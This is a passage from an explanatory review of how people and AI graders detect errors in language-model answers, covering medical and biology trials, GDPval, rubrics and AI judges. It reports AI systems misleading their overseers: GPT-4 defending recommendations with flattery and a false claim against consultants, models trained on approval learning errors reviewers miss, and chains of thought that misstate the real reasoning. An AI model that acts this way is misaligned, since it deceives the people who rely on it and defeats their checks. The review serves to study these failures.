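The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in a British study.

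Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the participant had to recognise it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. The participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

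Tests without human participants did not predict these results well. Bean and colleagues gave the models questions from medical licensing exams on the same topics as the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' results in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with them. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients' results were better and less varied than the real participants' results, and correlated only weakly with them.

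The trial's participants were healthy people reading about an imaginary illness, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it better or might panic. The result about courses of action matters more than the one about conditions, because someone can do the right thing without being able to name the condition. Even on their own, the models chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases, so perfect communication would not have prevented those errors.

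The three models also date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. A newer one might ask better questions, suggest fewer wrong conditions and state more clearly what to do. But this trial is a reason to test that with real people, since the older models' high scores when tested alone did not reveal the problem.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the medical trial, people only had to decide what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices had to do physical laboratory work. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Both groups had little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

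In the group with the models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of the others. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, even one that was large in relative terms. But the result makes it unlikely that these models could enable most beginners to complete such work.

Novices got much more out of language models when the work was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised their accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, and they often did about as well as the models alone, or better. Physical work is a plausible reason for the difference between the two studies, but they used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove it. A written test question contains most of the information the model needs, and the novice can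 submit the model's answer unchanged. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice what is going wrong, describe it to the model and then carry out the advice by hand.

Neither the medical trial nor the laboratory trial used a model from 2026, so they can't show how well people would do with current models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 92.1% on StepBench can't show this either, because nobody followed the plans.

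## Do experts catch errors that other readers miss?

In the British medical trial, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling a chatbot's relevant suggestions from its irrelevant ones. A doctor would presumably have done better, which is a reason to have experts check a model's answers. Experts notice errors that lay readers accept, but they also miss many, especially when they read a long answer once from start to finish.

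### Lay readers and inaccurate medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians and members of the public judge the same answers. GPT-3 wrote the answers to 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians then rated the accuracy of each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". They found 44% of the answers to be low-accuracy, meaning that most of the ratings were "maybe" or "no".

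96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, but also 87% of its low-accuracy ones. They called only 81% of the doctors' answers valid.

Lay approval is therefore almost useless as a check on accuracy. If 56% of a model's answers are accurate, about 58% of the answers that lay readers approve will be accurate. A rejection is more informative, since it raises the chance that an answer is a low-accuracy one from 44% to about 67%, but at these rates lay readers would reject fewer than one answer in ten.

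The 87% probably overstates the false acceptance rate. Three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough to label an answer low-accuracy, so some of the answers with that label may have been acceptable. At least three of the four physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When six other physicians judged the same material without knowing this, they rated GPT-3's answers about as highly as the doctors'.

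GPT-3 is an old model without reasoning training, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. Shekar and colleagues still expect lay readers to have the same difficulty with newer models. That seems likely, since a better model makes fewer errors but doesn't give the reader more medical knowledge.

### What trained reviewers miss

Training helps readers less than one might hope when they look for errors in long, mostly correct answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked the answers section by section and marked errors. GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors they might have missed. Finally, medical experts judged 834 sections, in nearly all of which the first readers had disagreed with each other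 or with GPT-5.

The medical experts found errors in about 84% of these sections. On average, the first readers had failed to flag about 83% of the faulty ones (the false acceptance rate). A separate group of fact checkers, who looked for published evidence on the same sections, got almost the same rate.

That rate applies only to disputed sections, and the final judges may have been too ready to find fault because, after a first look, they read comments describing the suspected errors. Medical experts called sections faulty 89% of the time. Two people doing so at random would agree on about 80% of sections, and pairs of experts who judged the same section agreed 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05.

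This mostly compares a general read with a closer look at one suspicious passage, and the closer look turned up far more errors. It doesn't cleanly separate lay from expert readers, because the first readers included medical professionals.

Reported errors don't always rise with expertise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged the same 70 ChatGPT answers about medicines. The beginner reported false information in 32 answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. There was only one person at each level, so differences in strictness could explain why the beginner reported more errors than the advanced evaluator. Each of the three still preferred a physician's answer to ChatGPT's in at least 68 of the 70 cases. These reviewers evidently found it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to decide whether either contained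 an error.

Planted errors give a more direct measure because the researchers know where the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when a planted rating was four points off, they caught it only 55% of the time.

An expert may give up a correct answer after seeing a model's wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. Fifteen of those 17 were among the 23 cases where the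 physician thought a source supported the model's answer. These numbers are small, and the model, Llama-4 Scout, is not a reasoning model.

Experts have an advantage partly because they know where to look. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers tested the system with questions chosen to probe particular abilities. One researcher opened the original paper to see whether the system had drawn on the right sections. That check would expose the errors that HalluHard found so common, where the source is real but doesn't support the claim. Checking sources this way is slow, so a reviewer with many answers to assess may skip it.

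### When public votes match expert votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, collects laypeople's judgments of model answers on a huge scale. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can ask follow-up questions. The visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

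The site turns the votes into one score per model. In the usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, a language model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so one that is three times as strong as another should win 75% of their contests. The score can't show whether a model wins because its answers are true or because they are pleasant to read. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that such votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward factual correctness. This fits the finding in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

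Companies can also influence the ranking. Some privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, according to research recounted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The same kind of selection weakens demonstrations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that people could inflate a model's rank by voting strategically, despite the site's protections.

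Some direct comparisons with experts support public voting. Chatbot Arena's founders reported in 2024 that its votes agreed with expert judgement, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes. Before voting on the coding site in *BigCodeArena* (2025), users can run the code that two models have written. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of these contests. They agreed with the users' votes in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases and with each other in 83.2%, so each programmer agreed with the users about as often as with the other programmer.

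*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) found something similar for animations of moving figures made by the reasoning model o3 and two competitors. The public agreed with the experts 84.3% to 88.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

In both of these cases, the voters could see the result. A program runs or crashes, and anyone can tell whether a figure made of dots walks like a person. People who visit a coding site can probably program, too. Readers can't check a drug dose just by looking at the answer, so good agreement on code and animations is weak evidence that the public would agree with pharmacists.

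*SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers about scientific literature, recruited experts because its founders considered a general audience unsuitable. Its first 102 voters had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers, and the site collected 20,832 votes. The choice of experts doesn't show how much worse the public would have voted.

### How professionals compare work blind

OpenAI applied the same side-by-side format to professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers picked 44 well-paid occupations done mostly on a computer, such as accountancy and law, from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any reference files and the finished product. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has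 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public.

Each model attempted each public task three times. Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request and files, and ranked the unlabelled work of the model and the human. Three people graded each attempt, and a comparison took over an hour on average.

The models tested included reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5, as well as the older GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human's. That result is from October 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

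Opus 4.1, the winner, did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy and following instructions. Experts evidently give credit for appearance as well as accuracy, and one weakness of this format is that a single win rate mixes the two. A client may reasonably care about both, but a tidy layout doesn't make up for a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's. The experts rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of verdicts, including about 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis. This review covered only the losses, so it could not catch dangerous errors that the first graders had missed in good-looking documents that won.

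Every task came with its full context. In a separate test with prompts cut to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. Real requests are often more like these shortened prompts.

### What expert review costs

The GDPval figures show how much of a model's speed is lost once someone has to check its work. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

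*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the human's working time and *w* the share of attempts that beat the human's work. For GPT-5, this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times as fast as a person, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast.

| Model | Work rated better than the human's | Speed without review | Speed with review and redoing |
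|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

*Speed compared with a professional working alone. GPT-4o is the only one that is not a reasoning model.*

The calculation underrates the models because a professional would often repair a nearly finished document instead of starting again. But it also overrates them by assuming that the reviewer always recognises bad work and by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

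### How far experts agree

The GDPval graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, suppose one of two documents is better and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. On this estimate, one expert picks the wrong document nearly one time in five. The majority of three experts would be wrong only about 8% of the time, which is a good reason to use three. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, three accountants who all like a clean layout may all pick the worse document because it has one.

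A second reader probably helps with factual questions as well. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians answered 22 of 30 test questions correctly (73.3%) when each question had one physician, and 55 of 60 (91.7%) when each had two and a ruling settled any disagreement. The two results come from different questions and small samples, so the true difference could be much smaller.

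Reviewers should not know which answers come from a model, because knowing can change their verdict. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Reviewers can sometimes recognise the source even when its name is hidden. Physicians in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* correctly identified 78% of clinicians' answers and 72% of the model's. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders who prefer the style of their own profession, or of a chatbot they use daily, could therefore favour answers in that style even in a blind test.

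Experts also have expertise in only one field. A carpenter can find the faults in a birdhouse plan but has no special reason to know why a wing produces lift. Fully checking an answer about a damp wall in a rented flat might take a builder, a lawyer and perhaps a doctor.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which appeared in April 2026, use physician-written rubrics instead of comparisons. A physician reads a conversation, lists what a good reply should contain or avoid, and assigns points to each item. A grader checks a model's reply against the list and adds up the points. The physician has to write each rubric only once, because graders can use it to mark any number of models. Rubrics also give partial credit and show which items a reply missed.

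The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop the first HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations. The best models' average scores doubled within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. These results are from 2025 and don't describe current models.

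Adding up points can hide a critical failure. Suppose a rubric for a message about chest pain has five items worth two points each, one of which is telling the person to call an ambulance. A reply that does everything else scores 8 out of 10, but the person may die. Making that item worth more points helps, but it would be safer to fail any reply that leaves it out, as How2Bench does with critical failures.

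A rubric can also miss errors its author did not foresee. In the British trial, a model gave a participant the Australian emergency number, and few physicians would think to write a rule against that.

Rubrics may also penalise good answers that take an unexpected route. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared models' explanations with experts' on 84 false claims that misrepresented real scientific papers. The researchers split the explanations into separate lines of reasoning, each about one fallacy. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched the expert's. Checking the rest against the paper raised the acceptable share to 81.6%, so more than 60% were valid but absent from the expert's explanation. Language models, including GPT-5 itself, did part of this checking, so that share may be too high. Even so, graders using a rubric based on one expert's explanation would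 probably mark down a lot of sound reasoning.

### When the model argues back

A professional may check a model's answer by questioning the model itself instead of looking elsewhere. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied this with Boston Consulting Group employees in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's suggestions.

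GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, first with more statistics that supported its conclusion. When a consultant kept pushing, its replies included apologies, flattery and emphasis on how much effort it had made, but the recommendation did not change. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments and appeals. One reply contained an apology for "the confusion", followed by a claim that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

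*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. The figures 72 and 244 could both be right if only 72 of the consultants challenged the model.

A list of persuasive tactics doesn't show how often they worked. The blogger Stephen Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer, in which case it was reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its answer. GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, and newer reasoning models may respond differently. Some models instead agree with whatever the user says, so challenging them is no more useful as a test. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat makes sense in either case. A consultant who recalculates a profit margin from the company's accounts learns whether the figure is right, however the model responds to a challenge.

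### What lay reviewers judge well

Only the intended reader can judge whether an answer is understandable. Shekar and colleagues' lay readers rated their understanding of doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers at 4.58, and of its low-accuracy answers at 4.48. They had reason to rate the doctors lower. One doctor's advice on taping fingers, for example, is a string of hurried notes full of typing errors. A physician who checks only the medicine might still pass it.

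More accurate answers may even be less clear to lay readers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The study had only ten lay readers and five physicians, so both patterns are uncertain. A larger review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians found occasional inaccuracies in them.

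Lay readers also know things about their own situation that expert reviewers don't. Someone with an early flight knows that it leaves on a Sunday, and someone building a shelf knows which tools they own. Lay readers can judge whether an answer addresses their problem and fits their budget, even if they can't judge whether it is true.

Asking beginners what they would do next, or letting them start the task, is more reliable than asking whether they understood the answer, since readers found GPT-3's bad answers almost as easy to follow as its good ones. A beginner may then find gaps that an expert fills in without noticing, such as the cooking time missing from a recipe for spiced nuts.

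## Why are the errors hard to spot?

Even trained reviewers miss many of the errors in models' answers because of how models write, how developers train them, and how people check them. Controlled experiments support some of these explanations, but others rest on little more than common sense.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

A reader who can't judge an answer directly may judge the explanation instead. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 adults in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

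With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

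In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. Some participants saw a long one (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some a short one (24 to 34 words), and some only a statement of how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more confident the participants were. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. The extra words could not have made the multiple-choice answers more accurate, because the models chose each answer before explaining it.

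This is good evidence that length makes an answer more convincing, since the researchers balanced the lengths across questions and participants. The size of the effect today is less certain, because none of the three models is a reasoning model and most participants knew little about the exam subjects. A longer explanation might also help a user who can search the web, because it contains more statements to look up.

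### When the stated reasoning isn't the real one

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions. They asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

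In 99% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the river was not south of the salt flat, explaining in one case that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But in 63% of runs, it wrongly said that the salt flat was not south of the river, in one case because "south of" means little for places on different continents. Somebody who had asked only the second question might well have accepted that argument.

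The full test had 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other, and if the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for thinking. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

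Some of these contradictions may come from faulty recall, since a model can recall a different fact when a question is reworded. But in 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the facts didn't, which faulty recall can't explain. More thinking didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful with the largest thinking allowance, because it invented reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

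Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for cases where models used plainly illogical steps to reach right answers to hard maths problems. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried a single example, wrote that it had made a "careful examination of the constraints", and ruled out infinitely many other cases. Reasoning models used such steps less often than ordinary models.

Newer research has found more such cases, though not in the strongest models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many in Qwen3-8B, a small model, including some where the chain of thought left out important parts of the decision. According to a study cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), hidden reasoning may be more faithful than the text users see. That would be bad for users because they often get only an answer and a summary, so they miss doubts like those Sathyanathan and colleagues found in chains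 of thought.

In reasoning models, unfaithful reasoning probably causes few of the missed errors on simple factual comparisons. Its frequency in practical advice is unknown, because a practical question, such as one about a damp wall, has no opposite version to compare it with. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest using a chain of thought to reject answers rather than to approve them. A visible flaw in the argument is a reason to doubt the answer, but a convincing argument may have little to do with how the model reached it.

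### Checking removes the obvious errors first

Reviewers catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones, so the errors that remain after review tend to be hard to spot. Suppose a model's answers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, 8 obvious and 16 subtle errors remain. Review alone has raised the share of subtle errors from a fifth to two thirds.

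The first reviewers caught 76 of the 100 errors. A second group with the same catch rates for obvious and subtle errors would catch only about 10 of the remaining 24, leaving about 1 obvious error and 13 subtle ones. A different kind of check, such as having somebody follow the instructions, would probably find more than another reading.

The numbers are invented, but the share of subtle errors will rise whenever reviewers catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones, which is almost true by definition. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic, saying that people easily catch obvious hallucinations but accept plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. It is harder to say how large the effect is in real reviews.

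Fabricated references can get through scientific publishing. Fortune (2026) reported on an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz, of Columbia University, and his colleagues. The audit covered 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, or about one paper in 830. Topaz had started looking after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into his own work.

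Anyone who searches for a fabricated reference will find nothing, so the error is hard to spot only for readers who don't search. The audit covered only published papers, so it can't measure what share of fabricated references reviewers had caught.

### Training on human approval

Training on human approval can filter errors in a similar way. Errors lower the model's reward only when people notice them, so the model may learn to make errors that people miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models that are now well out of date.

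Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human judgements. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests. Reviewers then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program.

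| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Reviewers' false acceptance rates.*

The models barely became more accurate, so reviewers were accepting more wrong answers. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes reviewers looked for first, and its faulty programs could pass all the tests reviewers wrote.

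But these figures may be weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found what they consider major bugs. For example, the reward models received only truncated text, so they may not have had enough information to tell good answers from bad. When the critics fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

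Wen and colleagues reply that people who judge AI answers in practice also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the truncation and that such flaws would exaggerate the effect. The objection seems strong, because reviewers who are short of time differ from a reward model that never sees part of the text. The critics don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

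More recent experiments found the same pattern with AI judges instead of people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained to satisfy three AI judges did not become more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models learned wrong answers that their judge had accepted. A stricter judge almost stopped this, but for every 100 new questions, the models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that reward models trained only to match people's choices relied more on style.

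These results make it plausible that training a model to win approval hides its errors from whoever gives the approval. They don't show how much it hides from people, since an AI judge may miss different errors than people do.

### The cost of checking

Users gain less from checking answers when errors are rarer. If a check takes 5 minutes and catches half of all faulty answers, and a missed fault takes 2 hours to repair, checking saves an average of 60 minutes per faulty answer. It is therefore worth doing only if more than one answer in twelve is faulty.

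Suppose that a new model reduces faulty answers from 15 per 100 to 8. A user who knows this will sensibly stop checking. The user's checks missed 7 or 8 of the old model's faulty answers per 100, and without checks, all 8 of the new model's get through. The user has saved over eight hours of checking, but their work contains about as many errors as before.

That is reasonable if the user also has to deal with the errors, but often somebody else does. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents said AI moved work to the people who received its output, who then had to verify claims or redo the task. One respondent hated being asked to check AI-written documents and compared it to "subcontracting the work to ME".

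Checking an answer can also take nearly as long as doing the task. Someone who asked for a summary to avoid reading a paper would save no time if they checked the summary as thoroughly as HalluHard's student labellers did.

People may also check too little when checking would be worthwhile. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) studied a related tendency they call AI complacency in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one experiment, participants compared four AI-written posts for a clothing shop with a list of facts. Two posts were wrong, including one that said the shop was always open.

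Le and Kunz told some participants that they were responsible for checking everything and would have to justify their decisions to a manager, and told the others that a basic check was enough. Participants who felt less responsible scored higher on a measure of complacency, and each extra point on that measure was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the false opening hours. Complacency had no clear effect on whether people accepted the two accurate posts.

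This supports the idea that people check less when nobody holds them to account. Le and Kunz didn't test whether the rarity of errors matters, because they kept the share of wrong posts fixed at half. The claim that people get careless because AI errors are rare therefore rests mostly on analogy with other monitoring jobs, such as watching automated systems in aircraft.

Surveys give a rough idea of how often people check AI output. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 American workers rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. The survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, so it is weak evidence. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking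 said they checked at least some of the time.

The two results are compatible, since a person who checks occasionally also checks "some of the time". Both surveys rely on self-reports, which probably make people look more careful than they are. Neither survey measures whether the checks found any errors.

Warning users about errors helps only in some cases. Scientific American describes a study in which Boston University researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about the summaries checked them more often, but the warning about maths had no significant effect.

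### Omissions leave nothing to look up

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page prompts a reader to look for them, whereas a reader who doubts a statement can look it up. To notice that the birdhouse instructions give no depth, a reader has to picture cutting the side panels. Someone who has built a birdhouse before will probably do this, but a beginner may not notice until they are ready to cut the wood.

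Clinical notes have the same problem. Axios reports on a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which AI-generated notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. First-year medical students who used the AI drafts to revise their own notes generally maintained their notes' quality. They could compare the drafts with their own notes, but a doctor who later reads only an AI note can't tell whether the patient never mentioned the duration or the software left it out.

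This cause has the least evidence. The Yale study and How2Bench show that models omit important details, but neither compared how often readers notice omissions and equally important false statements. Researchers could test this by planting both in the same answers and giving half the readers a checklist of what a complete answer should contain. If omissions are hard to spot because nothing prompts readers to look for them, the checklist should help much more with omissions than with false statements.

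### Fewer errors or better-hidden ones?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that better models make fewer errors of every kind and more often indicate when an answer is uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary ones, and Gemini 4 Carbon gave few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, partly because it often abstained.

Admitting doubt can also help readers. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording of an explanation (such as "I am not sure") matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of ordinary explanations were. However, they were no better at answering the exam questions themselves.

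A rising false acceptance rate doesn't refute the optimistic view. The table below starts from the example with 100 errors and changes the model in three ways.

| Model | Errors made | Errors accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Half as many errors of each kind | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 90% fewer obvious errors, as many subtle ones | 28 | 17 | 60% |
| As many errors, but harder to spot | 100 | 50 | 50% |

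*In the last row, reviewers catch 60% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. In the other rows, they catch 90% and 20%.*

Removing most of the obvious errors raises the false acceptance rate to 60%, even though fewer errors get through than with the original model. Making the same errors harder to spot gives a lower rate of 50%, but twice as many errors get through as with the original model. Readers therefore can't distinguish the two cases by the false acceptance rate alone.

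A better test would give the same questions to an old and a new model. Experts with plenty of time would find the errors and sort them by kind, such as wrong quantities, missing steps and citations that don't support the claim. Other reviewers would then check the answers under a time limit, without knowing which model wrote them. For each kind of error, reviewers should catch about the same share from both models if the new one just makes fewer errors, but a smaller share from the new model if its errors are harder to spot.

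Sorting faults by kind matters because training can reduce some kinds and increase others. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) counted reasoning faults in maths solutions before and after training with a rubric. Unexplained leaps to the answer fell from 175 to 50, while one category of minor faults rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the solutions had become more detailed.

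The test should also record which answers the model marked as doubtful. To be useful, a warning must appear much more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model ends every answer with "please check this", it flags all its errors, but readers can't tell which answers to check.

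## Can AI graders do the checking?

Checking answers by hand takes experts a long time. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to check health claims against published evidence, which took about six minutes per claim. At that rate, checking 10,000 answers with ten claims each would take 10,000 hours.

HalluHard, How2Bench and StepBench therefore rely on AI graders, which are language models that mark other models' answers, so a grader's mistakes affect the published scores.

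### What the grader has to go on

A grader with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. If the reference gives 1957 as the year Toyota came to the United States and a model answers 1958, the grader can mark the answer wrong without knowing anything about Toyota. A grader with a rubric still has to recognise each item in the answer, but an expert has already decided which items matter.

A grader with web search has to find the evidence itself, as HalluHard's checker does. A grader with none of these aids has only what it learned in training. That may be enough for famous facts. But if a question is so obscure that one model gets it wrong, another model may not have learned the correct answer either, in which case it can judge only whether the response looks right.

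Earlier experiments support this. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test called FBI, in which researchers planted faults in good answers. On average, AI graders missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases, but they did better with a reference. In a 2023 test called FELM, graders built on GPT-4 were far from reliable at finding factual errors, but retrieved documents consistently helped them.

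A reference helps only if it is right. A grader that used the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam would reproduce their errors.

### Persuasive reasoning

A grader without a reference answer might do better if it could read the model's chain of thought, since a mistake there could reveal a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using 500 questions from each of several datasets. Each grader saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning, and had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Tu and colleagues used another model, which had the reference answers, to determine which answers were correct.

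The table shows the false acceptance rates for questions that people had typed into Google.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
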